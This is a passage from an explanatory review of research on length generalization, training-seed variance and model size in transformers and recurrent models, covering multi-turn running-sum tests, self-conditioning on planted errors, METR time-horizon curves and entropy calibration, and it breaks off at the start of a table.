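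Zhao and colleagues found both kinds of curve in their counting data. With the same training data and settings, seed 93 gave a sudden jump and seed 205 a nearly straight line. They had picked these seeds out of 250 as the most extreme, so most curves will fit neither kind as clearly. A seed that does well at one size has no advantage at the next, because the same seed number produces unrelated starting weights in a wider network. Each curve is therefore a series of separate random draws.

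A well-known objection to findings of sudden jumps is that exact-match scoring creates them by hiding partial progress. To check this, Zhao and colleagues averaged the loss on each answer's worst-predicted token over all answers. This measure has no threshold, yet the addition runs still formed two groups. On counting, the failing group was more spread out, and the evidence for a clean split is weaker.

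The counting results also don't fully fit the pattern in the maths and parity studies, where size didn't help extrapolation once models did equally well within the training range. One-layer counting models scored almost perfectly at the training lengths, but all of them failed at length 60, however wide they were. Deeper models often succeeded at that length, so depth helped extrapolation in a way that accuracy within the training range didn't show.

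Adding width was less reliable than adding depth. In four-layer counting models, mean accuracy at length 60 first fell and then rose as width increased. Average accuracy among successful runs (here, those above 50%) kept rising, so the mean fell only because a smaller share of runs succeeded. Parameter count does not distinguish added width from added depth, although the two had different effects on this task.

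### Position encoding and data format

Zhao and colleagues tested their addition models on only five more digits than in training. Zhou, Alon and colleagues (2024) achieved much longer extrapolation in *Transformers Can Achieve Length Generalization But Not Robustly*. They trained a 25-million-parameter transformer on sums of up to 40 digits, and their best run got more than 98% of 100-digit sums right, at 2.5 times the training length. They achieved this by changing how the model represents the problem, without making it larger.

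Adding two digits and a carry is easy for a transformer. Finding the right two digits in a long input is harder. When models trained on 10-digit sums failed at 11 digits, they had often added digits next to the correct ones. The successful recipe attacked this problem in several ways:

- The numbers run from the last digit to the first, so each output digit depends only on two input digits and the previous carry.
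- Index hints, letters placed before the digits, mark which ones belong together. With hints, 42 + 39 = 81 becomes a4b2 + a3b9 = a8b1 (shown here in the normal digit order).
- A position encoding called FIRE bases attention on the distance between two tokens relative to the current position. This ratio stays between 0 and 1 at any length, so a longer sum does not push it out of range.
- During training, the model receives position numbers drawn at random, in increasing order, from a range longer than any test, which makes large position numbers familiar.

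Index hints mattered most. Without them, none of the four position encodings tested extrapolated to longer sums, and two did poorly even on 40-digit sums. With hints, FIRE was the only one whose best run stayed near-perfect up to 100 digits. The other three, rotary encoding (which rotates the internal vectors according to position), KerpleLog (which weakens attention with distance) and no position encoding, declined visibly after about 60 digits.

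The length of the training examples also had a large effect. Models trained on up to 10 digits did not extrapolate. Those trained on up to 20 digits extrapolated to 25, those trained on up to 30 reached 45, and those trained on up to 40 reached 100. The training sets for the longer ranges had fewer examples, so a larger dataset doesn't explain the gain.

The 98% figure comes from the best of ten runs. Zhou and colleagues gave all ten the same data in the same order and changed only the starting weights. Every run reached near-zero training loss and perfect accuracy within the training range, but accuracy at 100 digits varied widely, and two runs got almost nothing right. A further test combined three sets of starting weights with five data orders. The data order also made a large difference, although some starting weights gave good results with every order.

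Some of this spread arises because small differences in per-digit error rate become large differences in accuracy on long answers. If digit errors are independent, 98% accuracy on 100-digit sums means about 2 wrong digits in 10,000, and 80% means about 22. Excluding the two runs that failed almost completely, over 90% of wrong answers had a single wrong digit. So the better runs probably all learned a usable method and differed in how reliably they carried it out, whereas the two bad runs had a more basic fault.

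Zhou and colleagues then varied model size and found only a minor, inconsistent effect. They compared the 25-million-parameter model with a 268-million-parameter one, using all four position encodings. The larger model extrapolated slightly better after training on up to 10 or 20 digits. After training on up to 30 or 40, it did better with rotary encoding and KerpleLog but worse with FIRE and with no encoding. A 5-million-parameter model with FIRE, trained on up to 40 digits, reached 80% accuracy at 100 digits and beat the 268-million-parameter model. At 2 million parameters, accuracy fell on longer sums, which suggests a minimum size for the task. Larger models did not noticeably reduce the differences between runs.

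Zhou and colleagues' size comparison seems to conflict with the rising success rates that Zhao and colleagues found, but it uses the best of five runs. If a small model succeeds 30% of the time and a large one 60%, the best of five runs will succeed 83% of the time for the small model and 99% for the large one. The graph would usually show a good model at both sizes, even though the large model succeeds twice as often. Zhou and colleagues also list a single learning rate and training duration for all sizes, which may not have suited the largest model. Their experiment is good evidence that size is no substitute for a suitable format and encoding, but much weaker evidence about whether size makes success more likely.

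### Recurrent models

Recurrent models don't need a position encoding. They read one token at a time and compress everything so far into a state, a fixed-size set of numbers that they update at each step. They can repeat the same update for as long as the input lasts.

In *Understanding and Improving Length Generalization in Recurrent Models*, Buitrago Ruiz and Gu (2025) trained two modern kinds of recurrent models, Mamba-2 and gated linear attention, from scratch on ordinary text. They varied the maximum length of the training passages, then measured perplexity (the exponential of log loss) at each position in longer passages. When the training passages were too short, perplexity rose steeply at positions beyond the training length. Larger models needed longer training passages to avoid this.

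One proposed explanation is that the model reaches states that did not occur in training. In a 130-million-parameter Mamba-2 trained on passages of 2,048 tokens, the spread of the values in the state nearly doubled between positions 2,048 and 8,192. A model trained long enough on short passages overfits to the states that occur early in a passage.

The effect of size is less certain than the failure itself. These models had between 45 and 125 million parameters and trained on between 22.5 and 34 billion tokens, depending on size. The amount of training matters because an 85-million-parameter model began to fail at longer lengths only after extended training. A longer warm-up, the initial phase in which the learning rate rises, also made extrapolation worse in one model. Buitrago Ruiz and Gu report no repeated runs for the size comparison, and other recurrent models vary by seed. In *Attending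 to Memory Writes Reduces Seed Variability in Recurrent Length Generalization* (2026), three runs of one design averaged 77% at length 80, with a standard deviation of 11 points.

Attempts to repair finished models provide better evidence for an effect of size. Buitrago Ruiz and Gu continued training for 100 steps, about 0.02% of the original training, but started each passage from a state other than zero. Starting from random noise helped a 370-million-parameter Mamba-2 slightly and did nothing for models of 780 million and 1.3 billion. Noise matched to the average and spread of real states helped the two smaller models considerably, but not the largest. Starting from the final state of an unrelated passage worked at every size, up to 32,000 tokens. The larger models needed more realistic starting states, but all three could be repaired with little additional training.

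On simpler tasks, some recurrent models extrapolate to longer sequences without any repair. In *On the "Induction Bias" in Sequence Models*, Ebrahimi, Defferrard and colleagues (2026) compared recurrent models with transformers on modular addition, which takes the remainder after dividing a sum by a number called the modulus. They used moduli from 2 (parity) to 100, trained the models on sequences of up to 5, 10, 20 or 30 numbers, and tested them at twice the maximum training length.

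The models learned in one of three formats. For the input 2 1 0 3 4 with modulus 5, the running remainders are 2, 3, 3, 1 and 0. A model either gave only the final 0, wrote out all five remainders after reading the whole input, or gave each remainder as soon as it read the corresponding number. The scores below count chance as 0 and perfect accuracy as 1:

| Architecture | Final answer only | Steps after the input | Steps alongside the input |
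|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer, 6 layers | About 0 | About 0 | About 0 |
| LSTM, an older recurrent design | From 0 to 1 | About 0, at most 0.18 | About 1, except with large moduli and mostly short training sequences |
| Dense state-space model | From 0 to 1 | About 0 | About 1 |

Many of the transformer's zeros in the "final answer only" column mean little because it had not learned those tasks even at the training lengths. The middle column is more informative because the transformer did learn sums of up to 30 numbers there, with only about 1,000 examples for parity, but was still no better than chance on sums of 60 numbers. The recurrent models also failed in that format. Ebrahimi and colleagues attribute this to memory, since a recurrent model must finish reading before it writes and then reconstruct every step from its state.

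They also measured whether learning one length helps with another. For sums modulo 5 with written steps, a single transformer trained on all lengths up to 10 needed about 3.6 times as many examples as a set of separate transformers, one for each length, needed in total. The single transformer seems to have learned a separate method for each length, and these methods interfered with each other. Recurrent models in the formats that suited them needed far fewer examples to learn all the lengths together than to learn them separately, and these were also the cases in which they extrapolated.

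Position encoding could instead explain the transformer's failure at double length. The main transformer follows GPT-2, whose standard design learns a separate vector for each position. If the experiment kept that design, the vectors for positions beyond the training range were untrained, so the model would be expected to fail there. Ebrahimi and colleagues also tried transformers with rotary encoding and found similar interference between lengths, but they report double-length accuracy only for the GPT-2 version. They varied model size only to measure how much data the models needed within the training range, so the near-zero scores don't show whether a larger transformer would extrapolate.

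The recurrent models' good results may depend on the task having few states. A sum modulo 5 has only five possible values, and short sequences pass through all of them. Text has no such limit, which would explain why Mamba-2 could reach unfamiliar states while the LSTM did not.

### From small models to large pretrained ones

Training a leading language model 200 times to measure how often it succeeds would take too much compute, so Zhao and colleagues started from pretrained Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters. They replaced the last attention layer and the output layer with random weights, then trained the whole model further on news text mixed with multiple-choice questions, repeating this 80 times at each size. When questions made up 10% of the data, the 0.5-billion-parameter runs split into a group near 0%, which had not relearned the answer format, and a group at or above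 the 25% expected from guessing. The 1.5-billion-parameter runs were all around or above 25%. Greater size made success more reliable here, as it did for the small addition models. But the experiment tested whether models relearned an answer format, not how they handled longer sequences. All the runs also shared most of their original pretrained weights, so they may vary less than models trained independently from the start.

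Full training runs with different seeds also vary widely. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) studied Pythia, a family of language models trained on ordinary text, at five sizes from 14 to 410 million parameters, with ten sets of starting weights for each size. Some abilities appeared abruptly, at unpredictable points in training, when a model learned the attention pattern needed for the task. *Physics of Language Models* (2025) found that scores on several benchmarks varied greatly across eight seeds for models with 1.3 billion parameters trained on 100 billion tokens. The scores still varied substantially when only the starting weights changed. None of these tests required outputs longer than those in training.

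Success rates measured on the small models therefore can't be applied to large ones. A model with billions of parameters has usually been trained on worked sums of many lengths, and it can write intermediate steps without special training, as the LaMDA coin experiments showed. It may therefore start with a method that a small transformer has to discover by luck. A large model also may not need index hints, even though a 25-million-parameter model depends on them.

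A single failed run does not prove that a model size is too small for a task, since other runs of that size might succeed. For the same reason, when each size is trained only once, the size at which performance jumps is a poor estimate of the minimum size for the task. A consistent ordering is more informative, because if size made no difference, four independently trained models of different sizes would rank from worst to best in order of size only once in 24 times. Testing the same four models on more problems measures those models more precisely, but it does not add training runs.

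## Running sums over many turns in the Qwen3 and Gemma 3 families

The small transformers in the addition experiments had to learn a working method during training, and in some runs they never did. Sinha and colleagues instead gave pretrained language models a task that nearly all of them could already do once, then counted how many times in a row each model could do it.

Sinha and colleagues chose an easy task because failures on long problems are hard to interpret. A model that makes a wrong move on turn 90 of a puzzle may lack a plan, lack a fact, or have both and still make a mistake in carrying out the plan (execution). They put the facts and the plan in the prompt so that the task tested only execution.

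### One word per turn

The prompt contains a dictionary of 100 five-letter English words, each paired with a whole number from −99 to 99. On every turn the user sends one word. The model looks up its number, adds it to the running total and replies with the new total and nothing else. With values from the paper's sample prompt, three turns go like this:

| Turn | Word | Value | Correct reply |
|---|---|---|---|
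| 1 | alarm | 88 | 88 |
| 2 | coach | −31 | 57 |
| 3 | doubt | −64 | −7 |

A model that replies 58 on turn 2 and −6 on turn 3 has made only one mistake, on turn 2, since 58 − 64 is −6. Step accuracy counts turn 3 as correct, while task accuracy counts the run as failed from turn 2 onwards.

The worked examples in the sample prompt have at most three turns, so longer conversations test whether the models can generalize to more turns than those examples have. However, the models may well have seen longer running totals in training.

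Sinha and colleagues ran the same 100 sequences through four Qwen3 models (4 to 32 billion parameters) and three Gemma 3 models (4 to 27 billion), and allowed no written reasoning. Every model except the two smallest was nearly always right on the first turn, but task accuracy then fell quickly. Larger models stayed accurate for more turns, and the gains showed no sign of shrinking over the sizes tested. Even so, the best model, Qwen3-32B, dropped below 50% within 15 turns.

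A horizon of 15 turns is short for a model that starts out almost perfect. It corresponds to a constant step accuracy of 95.5%. A perfect first-turn score in 100 runs would be compatible with a true error rate of up to about 3%, but if the model's error rate stayed at 3%, its horizon would be 23 turns. The model therefore probably became less accurate as the conversation went on, and the turn-by-turn scores show a decline.

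When Sinha and colleagues tested lookup and addition separately, the models stayed almost perfect over long conversations. Accuracy declined slowly when the user sent the number itself and the model only had to add it to its last total. It declined much faster when the model also had to look the number up. Keeping a total is apparently harder than either operation alone, especially when combined with a lookup.

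Part of the apparent effect of size may come from format errors, which smaller models made more often. Qwen3-8B made the most, writing sums such as 39 + 51 = 90 where the rules allowed only the total, and Sinha and colleagues scored these replies as wrong. They put format failures at around 10% overall and concluded that these were not the main source of error. However, one bad reply ends a run, so a 10% failure rate from the first turn would end half of all runs within seven turns. The failures may instead have come mostly late in the conversations, after the models had lost track of the total.

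Larger models may keep count for longer because they compute the same result by several internal routes, so that the errors average out. If so, a smaller model should benefit from answering several times and taking the most common answer. Sinha and colleagues tried this with Gemma 3 12B, drawing enough answers per turn to match the number of tokens that written reasoning would have used. Majority voting helped only slightly and did not make the model as reliable as a larger one.

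The small gain suggests that the model kept making the same mistakes, since voting can't remove an error that the model makes nearly every time. If the model erred on 5% of turns and its errors were independent between attempts, a majority vote of three attempts would err on at most 0.7% of turns, and the horizon would rise from about 14 turns to 95. Variation between attempts can therefore account for only a small share of the error, a share that researchers call error-incoherence. However, the test covered only one model, and it doesn't rule out a form of redundancy that repeated sampling fails to reproduce.

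### Planting errors in the history

In an ordinary run, the model's own mistakes accumulate in the conversation as it gets longer, and either the mistakes or the length could lower accuracy.

To separate the two effects, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier replies with artificial ones in the same format, made a chosen share of the totals wrong, and measured accuracy at turn 100. If all the earlier totals are correct, any loss of accuracy since turn 1 comes from the longer text. The number of turns stays the same, so if accuracy falls further as the share of wrong totals rises, the errors cause the additional drop.

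They found both effects. When the history was correct, accuracy was lower at turn 100 than on the first turn, but accuracy at turn 100 improved consistently with model size. Three much larger models, Qwen3-235B, DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 (about a trillion parameters), were almost perfect at turn 100. Increasing size therefore largely solved the long-context problem, at least up to 100 turns, but self-conditioning remained. Even these models became less accurate as the share of errors in their history rose.

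In the maths and parity experiments, size brought no clear benefit once models did equally well within the training range. Here, with correct histories, most of the models were about equally accurate on turn 1, but the larger ones lost less accuracy as the conversation grew longer and were more accurate at turn 100. The models may not have started exactly level, though, because first-turn scores near 100% can hide small differences in error rate.

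Sinha and colleagues describe the effect of size on self-conditioning in two ways. In the main text they claim that size does not reduce it. In the caption of the figure that shows the experiment, they write that size increases it. Both can be true of the same data, depending on what one compares. Take two invented models:

| | Accuracy at turn 100, correct history | Accuracy at turn 100, history with errors | Loss of accuracy | Growth in error rate |
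|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller model | 60% | 40% | 20 points | 1.5 times |
| Larger model | 98% | 70% | 28 points | 15 times |

The larger model loses more from the errors by both measures, but it is still more accurate in both conditions. It is therefore the better choice for a user, although greater size doesn't make models robust to their own mistakes.

There is also reason to expect a stronger effect in larger models. If a model self-conditions because text with errors is likely to continue with more errors, it is using the same ability that lets it learn a task from a few examples in its prompt, and larger models are better at learning this way.

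Planted errors may not affect a model the way its own errors do. *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models* (2025) describes an attempt to train models to correct themselves by inserting artificial errors, followed by corrections, into written reasoning. The models learned to correct the artificial errors reliably but not the ones they tended to make themselves, even though the two kinds had similar overall distributions. Real errors depended on their context in a way that the artificial ones didn't. Tests with planted totals could therefore overstate or understate how much a model's own mistakes affect it.

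In a second test, without planted errors, Sinha and colleagues limited Gemma 3 12B's context to its most recent turns, which removed its older mistakes. The model stayed accurate for more turns, and it did better the fewer turns its context held. A shorter history also means less text, so this test, unlike the one with planted errors, can't separate the effect of past mistakes from the effect of length. Limiting the history also suits this task particularly well, because the last total contains everything the model needs from earlier turns.

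Sinha and colleagues looked for the same problem in realistic work by reading annotated failures of AI agents on three benchmarks. They judged that the agent had repeated or built on its earlier mistakes in roughly 20% of the failures on GAIA (general research questions), 33% on WebShop (online shopping) and 48% on ALFWorld (household tasks in a simulated home). These estimates are rough because whether a step in such a task was a mistake is often a matter of opinion. An agent may also repeat a bad search because it has no better idea, whether or not it can see its first attempt.

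### Reasoning before each answer

Self-conditioning disappeared when the Qwen3 models used their thinking mode, in which they write out reasoning before they answer. Accuracy at turn 100 stayed about the same whatever the share of errors in the history, even when every earlier total was wrong.

Sinha and colleagues offer two possible reasons. The reinforcement learning that trained the models to think rewards correct answers, so it may weaken their tendency to continue text in the most likely way. The other possibility is that the software deletes the reasoning from earlier turns, so the model approaches each turn afresh. In the reasoning they inspected, the models did not refer to their earlier totals. A model that ignores its earlier totals presumably has to recompute the sum from the words, and errors in those totals can't affect its answer.

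The experiments don't settle which reason matters more, because the Qwen3 and Gemma 3 models differed both in training and in whether their earlier reasoning stayed in the conversation. Written reasoning alone was not enough to prevent self-conditioning, since Gemma 3 models that reasoned when prompted still self-conditioned. But their earlier reasoning stayed in the conversation, and here the researchers had to write it themselves, including the mistakes. When the researchers deleted it, as the software does for Qwen3, the Gemma 3 models stopped reasoning.

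Asking the models to check their work was less effective. Gemma 3 models that recalculated the full sum on every turn did better at first, then ran out of context window, the maximum amount of text a model can take in. The Qwen3 thinking models gained almost nothing from the instruction and sometimes made arithmetic errors during the check.

Size still helped when models reasoned. When Sinha and colleagues increased the number of words per turn to ten, the horizon rose with size in both families. Some of the difference between sizes may have come from the amount of text, because Gemma 3 12B filled its context window and then stopped giving valid answers.

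Reasoning had a far larger effect when the model had to add many numbers in a single reply. For each model, the researchers searched for the longest list of words that it could sum correctly at least 80% of the time:

| Model | Longest list in one turn |
|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B, Gemma 3 27B, DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2, answering directly | 6 words or fewer |
| DeepSeek-R1, with reasoning | More than 100 |
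| Gemini 2.5 Pro, with reasoning | 120 |
| Grok 4, with reasoning | 384 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet, with reasoning | 432 |
| GPT-5, with reasoning | 2,176 |

Kimi K2 has more than 30 times as many parameters as Qwen3-32B, but neither could handle more than six words without reasoning. DeepSeek-R1 is the reasoning version of DeepSeek-V3, so the gain from six words or fewer to more than 100 came without adding parameters. These models date from 2025 or earlier, and the exact figures are now mainly of historical interest.

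A transformer could in principle learn to add a list of numbers in parallel, without any written steps. Sinha and colleagues therefore repeated the test with products of 2 × 2 matrices, which computer scientists believe a transformer can't compute in parallel this way. No model could multiply even two matrices without reasoning, but the models again managed much longer chains when they could reason.

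Performance also depends on how the work is divided into turns. When Sinha and colleagues fixed the total number of additions and varied only the number per turn, Qwen3-32B did worse with many short turns, while Gemma 3 12B did best at either extreme and badly in between. A horizon measured at one word per turn therefore can't simply be converted into a horizon for ten words per turn.

The researchers acknowledge that the running sum is a limited test. A model that can't do it will struggle with long real tasks, but a model that can may still fail at them, because real tasks offer many possible actions and often more than one good plan. Task accuracy also doesn't measure whether a model notices and fixes its mistakes, which would be enough in much ordinary work. The results are for existing models and could change with training on this kind of task.

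### Related tests from 2026

*Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (Serval, 2026) tested the same four Qwen3 sizes, without reasoning, on a different long task. The model receives 400 records one at a time. In each reply, it writes how many records it has received, followed by the record's code, the sum of two integers and a copied token. If the code has appeared before, it must report a duplicate instead. Serval scored these parts separately and left the model's own replies in the history.

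The 8-billion-parameter model never lost count, in 8,000 steps on each of two machines. The running sum requires a lookup and an addition with two-digit numbers on every turn, whereas this counter only goes up by one, so the two results don't conflict. Recognising duplicates was harder, and the error rate rose late in the runs. The effect of size depended on which part Serval measured:

| Parameters | Runs that lost count, out of 20 | Rate of first duplicate errors per step after step 173 |
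|---|---|---|
| 4 billion | 14 | Too few runs left to compare |
| 8 billion | 0 | 0.013 |
| 14 billion | 0 | 0.0016 |
| 32 billion | 2 | 0.00046 |

The largest model's rate in the last column is based on only two errors, and the data don't clearly separate it from the 14-billion-parameter model. Both were clearly better than the 8-billion-parameter model. Counting did not improve steadily with size in the same way. The largest model also tended to fail either early or not at all. Of its 20 runs, 5 had an error within the first 25 steps and 6 had none in all 400. A single horizon figure would hide this split, although the evidence for it was not significant after Serval's strictest statistical correction.

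Serval also planted an error by adding 10 to the counter in the 8-billion-parameter model's own last reply around step 100. In all 20 runs, the counter was still 10 too high 16 to 20 steps later. Those later steps are correct under Sinha and colleagues' definition of step accuracy, because the model kept adding one. The planted error caused no new errors on the counter, so it did not produce self-conditioning, in which further errors become more likely. However, a single error on so simple a task is a much milder test than a history full of wrong totals.

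When the correct count was stated before every later message, all 20 runs returned to the true value within two steps. This reminder also helped when a block of irrelevant text came before each record: 15 of 20 runs lost count within 200 steps without it, and none did with it. The experimenter supplied the correct count, so a practical system would need another reliable source for it.

Some of the late errors in Serval's runs had nothing to do with earlier mistakes. Among steps with an error-free history, the rate of duplicate errors on one machine rose from 3 in 2,682 steps before step 200 to 5 in 385 afterwards. These counts are small, but the second machine gave almost the same ones. The later steps had more codes to remember and longer gaps between repeats, either of which could explain the rise. Serval tested compressed models on one task in French, so the size comparison needs repeating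 in other settings.

*Evaluating Temporal Consistency in Multi-Turn Language Models* (2026) supports the finding that models are less accurate when the history contains their own answers instead of correct ones. Its questions depend on a time period carried over from earlier turns. Accuracy on the final question improved with moderately longer conversations when the history contained correct answers, but fell quickly as conversations grew when it contained the model's own. This experiment doesn't isolate self-conditioning, because a model that has drifted into the wrong period will give wrong answers even if it makes no new mistakes.

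*Long-Horizon State Tracking in LLMs* (2026) reports a more hopeful result, in which a language model carried out MD5, a standard way to compute a file's digital fingerprint, through 196 tool calls that each depended on earlier ones. The paper presents this as evidence that compounding errors don't make such long chains impractical. Comparing several attempts at each basic operation made the arithmetic reliable, whereas voting did little for the running-sum task. Voting may work better on a small, isolated calculation than on a reply to a long conversation, where every attempt reads the same history.

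### A constant error rate on real tasks

Step accuracy on the running sum was not constant. METR's time horizons provide a way to test whether the error rate is constant on longer and more varied tasks.

*Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* offers a reason to expect a constant failure rate. If a task consists of many steps spread evenly over the time a human would need, and any step can end the attempt, then an agent has the same chance of failing in each minute's worth of work, just as a radioactive atom has the same chance of decaying in each minute. The agent's 50% horizon is then its half-life, which is enough to predict its success rate at every task length. For example, an agent with a half-life of two hours succeeds on half of all two-hour tasks, a quarter of four-hour tasks and an eighth of six-hour tasks.

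Under a constant failure rate, the 80% horizon is 0.32 times as long as the 50% horizon. On 8 May 2026, METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its results and estimated the model's 50% horizon as "at least 16 hours". A constant failure rate would imply an 80% horizon of at least 5.2 hours, but the reported figure was 3 hours 6 minutes, less than a fifth of the 50% horizon.

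Some of the gap may come from how METR calculates the two numbers, so it may be weaker evidence against a constant rate than it looks. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* states that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. Human completion times are also least certain for the longest tasks, since researchers often have to estimate them.

METR doesn't measure the 80% horizon separately. As METR (2026) explains in a post on its modelling assumptions, it fits an S-shaped logistic curve to each model's results and reads both horizons off that curve. The curve has two adjustable numbers, the 50% horizon h and a slope β that sets how quickly success falls with task length. The 80% horizon is

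h × (1/4)^(1/β)

This equals 0.32 × h only if β is about 1.22. Horizons of 16 hours and 3 hours 6 minutes imply a flatter curve, with a β of about 0.84. Anything that makes the fitted curve too flat will make the constant-rate model look worse.

A few failures on very short tasks flatten the whole logistic curve, because the curve predicts almost certain success on them. This lowers the 80% horizon and raises the 50% horizon. METR demonstrated this with Claude Opus 4.6 by changing the data so that the model succeeded on every task under 15 minutes. Its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the change only turned failures into successes, and its 80% horizon almost doubled to over 2 hours. A constant failure rate predicts an 80% horizon of 3.9 hours from the original 50% horizon and 2.9 hours from the altered one, so the change removed much of the gap between the predicted and fitted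 80% horizons.

Errors in the human times also flatten the curve. METR estimates that 80% of individual human attempts fall within a factor of three of a task's true length, and 80% of researchers' estimates within a factor of four. If a three-hour task is recorded as taking one hour, failures on it count against the model's performance on one-hour tasks. METR's rough correction would lower the 50% horizons of leading models by about 30% and raise their 80% horizons by about 20%. For Claude Mythos Preview, this would give a 50% horizon of about 11.2 hours and an 80% horizon of about 3.7 hours. Their ratio, 0.33, is almost exactly what a constant failure rate would produce, but this may be a coincidence. METR made the estimate before it added this model, and it could not rule out a reduction of anywhere from 0 to 60% in the 50% horizon or an increase of anywhere from 0 to 50% in the 80% horizon.

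The choice of tasks adds more uncertainty than any of these calculations. METR has about 230 tasks, none longer than 30 hours. Its confidence intervals often extend by a factor of two in both directions, so ratios between horizons are also imprecise.

Tasks of the same length also differ greatly in difficulty. Of the tasks that take a human expert 90 minutes to 3 hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Its 50% horizon was about 2 hours 17 minutes. If it had an even chance on every task in that range, six attempts at a task would all have the same result only about 3% of the time. Pooling such results can flatten the curve even if the failure rate is constant within each task, as in the earlier example of easy and hard tasks.

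Ord gave up the constant rate because of Hamilton's analysis, which used a Weibull curve, a standard extension of the half-life formula:

success rate = exp(−(t / λ)^k)

Here t is the length of the task and λ sets the timescale. The failure rate is constant when k = 1 and falls as the task goes on when k is below 1. Hamilton estimated a k below 1 for every AI model, usually about 0.6. Improvements from one model to the next came mainly from a larger λ, with little change in k. For humans, the estimated k was about 0.37, so a human with the same 50% horizon as an AI model would do better on very long tasks but worse on very short ones.

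With k = 0.6, the 80% horizon is about 0.15 times the 50% horizon, or 2.4 hours for a 50% horizon of 16 hours. A constant failure rate would give 5.2 hours, and the reported 3 hours 6 minutes lies between the two. Hamilton fitted the curve to METR's pooled results, so errors in the human times and the mixture of easy and hard tasks also affect k. A value below 1 therefore doesn't prove that the failure rate falls during any one task.

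The choice of curve matters most to users who need high reliability. With a 50% horizon of 16 hours, a constant failure rate gives a 99% horizon of about 14 minutes, while a Weibull curve with k = 0.6 gives about 50 seconds. Ord notes that METR's logistic curve fits the data about as well as the Weibull curve, or slightly better, but gives 99% horizons about 20 times as long. METR doesn't report a 99% horizon because it would need many more very short tasks to measure one.

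METR's horizons also can't be compared directly with the number of turns in a running sum. A time horizon measures how hard a task is by how long it takes people, and METR (2026) warns against reading it as how long an AI can work independently. METR also counts 1,000 separate one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done 1,000 times, because many people could divide them up. Its typical long task is something like debugging a complex system, where each repair reveals a new problem. A model that loses a running total after 15 turns without reasoning may still complete software work that takes a person hours when it can reason and use tools.

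METR's results also cannot show how much of the growth in horizons comes from model size. Developers have not disclosed the parameter counts of most leading models, including Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. METR has tested some models of known size, such as gpt-oss-120b, DeepSeek-R1 and Kimi K2 Thinking, but they come from different developers and differ in training. To isolate the effect of size, METR would need to run several models from one family on the same tasks, with the same tools and allowance for reasoning.

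## Uncertainty that grows with the length of generated text

A story or an encyclopedia article can continue in many acceptable ways, so researchers can't count wrong steps as they can in a running sum. They instead use entropy calibration, which compares a model's uncertainty over its own text with its log loss on human text. Most of this work uses base models, which are trained to predict text but have had no post-training. Their uncertainty rises as they generate text, and on prose it rises almost as fast in large models as in small ones.

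### Entropy calibration

A model's entropy at one step measures how widely it spreads its probability over the possible next tokens. It is the average of −ln p over tokens that the model itself picks, where p is the probability it gave to each. Log loss averages the same quantity over tokens that people picked:

entropy H = average of −ln p(token) over text the model writes

log loss L = average of −ln p(token) over text people write

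A model is entropy calibrated if H = L, and its calibration error is H − L. These quantities are in nats when computed with natural logarithms. An entropy of 2.3 nats is the uncertainty of a choice among ten equally likely tokens, since e^2.3 is about 10.

Suppose a model gives three words the probabilities 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25. Its entropy is 0.5 × 0.693 + 0.5 × 1.386 = 1.04 nats. Its log loss depends on how often people use each word:

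| How often people use the three words | Log loss | The model is |
|---|---|---|
| 50%, 25%, 25% | 1.04 | calibrated |
| 80%, 10%, 10% | 0.83 | underconfident (too much entropy) |
| 20%, 40%, 40% | 1.25 | overconfident (too little entropy) |
| 50%, 50%, 0% | 1.04 | calibrated, but wrong |

In the last row, the model gives a quarter of its probability to a word that nobody uses, yet its calibration error is zero. A low calibration error is therefore little evidence of a good model unless log loss is low too. An extreme case is a model that ignores context and draws each word according to its overall frequency. Its text is incoherent, but its entropy never drifts, as Braverman, Chen and colleagues (2019) point out in *Calibration, Entropy Rates, and Memory in Language Models*.

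In a long text, H, unlike L, also reflects any odd words the model has already written. This kind of confidence is separate from a model's confidence that an answer is correct.

### Four early models

Braverman and colleagues gave four language models passages of human text to continue, and measured their entropy 700 steps into the continuation. The table gives the results as numbers of equally likely words:

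| Model | Training text | Predicting human text | Step 700 of its own text | Difference in nats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | Penn Treebank | 58.3 | 93.1 | 0.47 |
| Larger LSTM | Google Billion Words | 29.8 | 49.4 | 0.51 |
| Transformer | Google Billion Words | 28.1 | 34.7 | 0.21 |
| GPT-2 | WebText | 23.7 | 61.2 | 0.95 |

GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, was the best of the four at predicting human text but drifted the most. The comparison between models isn't fair, because they had different training data and the researchers had to test GPT-2 on *New York Times* articles in place of OpenAI's unpublished test data. GPT-2's results still show that a model can predict the next word well and be unstable over hundreds of words.

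Entropy rises with length only when the model builds on its own output, much as wrong totals led to more wrong totals in the running sums. When a model reads human text, more context makes the next token easier to predict. *Large language models and the entropy of English* (2025) found that as the context grows, a 1-billion-parameter model becomes almost certain of the next token at a growing share of positions.

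Braverman and colleagues also proved a limit on how far entropy can drift. Let ε be the amount by which the model's log loss per token exceeds the lowest loss that any model could reach on that text. Over T tokens the excess adds up to εT. A general result called Pinsker's inequality then limits how much the average of any bounded quantity can differ between human text and the model's text. The limit is the quantity's largest possible value multiplied by √(2εT). Here the quantity is −ln p for the whole text, which is at most about T × ln M if the vocabulary has M tokens. (The proof mixes in a little random text to rule out probabilities near zero.) Dividing by T gives the limit per token:

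|H − L| ≤ √(2ε(T + 1)) × (ln M + ln(1/ε) / T)

With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and an excess loss of only 0.0001 nats, the limit is 1.6 nats for a text of 100 tokens and 3.1 nats for one of 400. The limit grows with the square root of the text's length T, so quadrupling the length doubles it. At about 5,000 tokens it passes 10.8 nats, the entropy of picking tokens uniformly at random, so it rules nothing out for longer texts.

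This is a worst case, and real models may drift much less, but Braverman and colleagues describe a hypothetical model that reaches it. The model writes perfectly, except that at every word it has a 1 in 1,000 chance of switching permanently to random words. On human text, this flaw raises its log loss by only about 0.001 nats per word, too little to notice. Yet by the 1,000th word, 63% of the model's own texts have turned into gibberish. Training on next-token prediction does very little to correct such a flaw.

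### Nineteen models from four families

GPT-2 is tiny by current standards, so the drift might have been a fault of small models. Cao, Valiant and Liang (2025), in *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models*, tested this on 19 base models:

| Family | Parameters (billions) |
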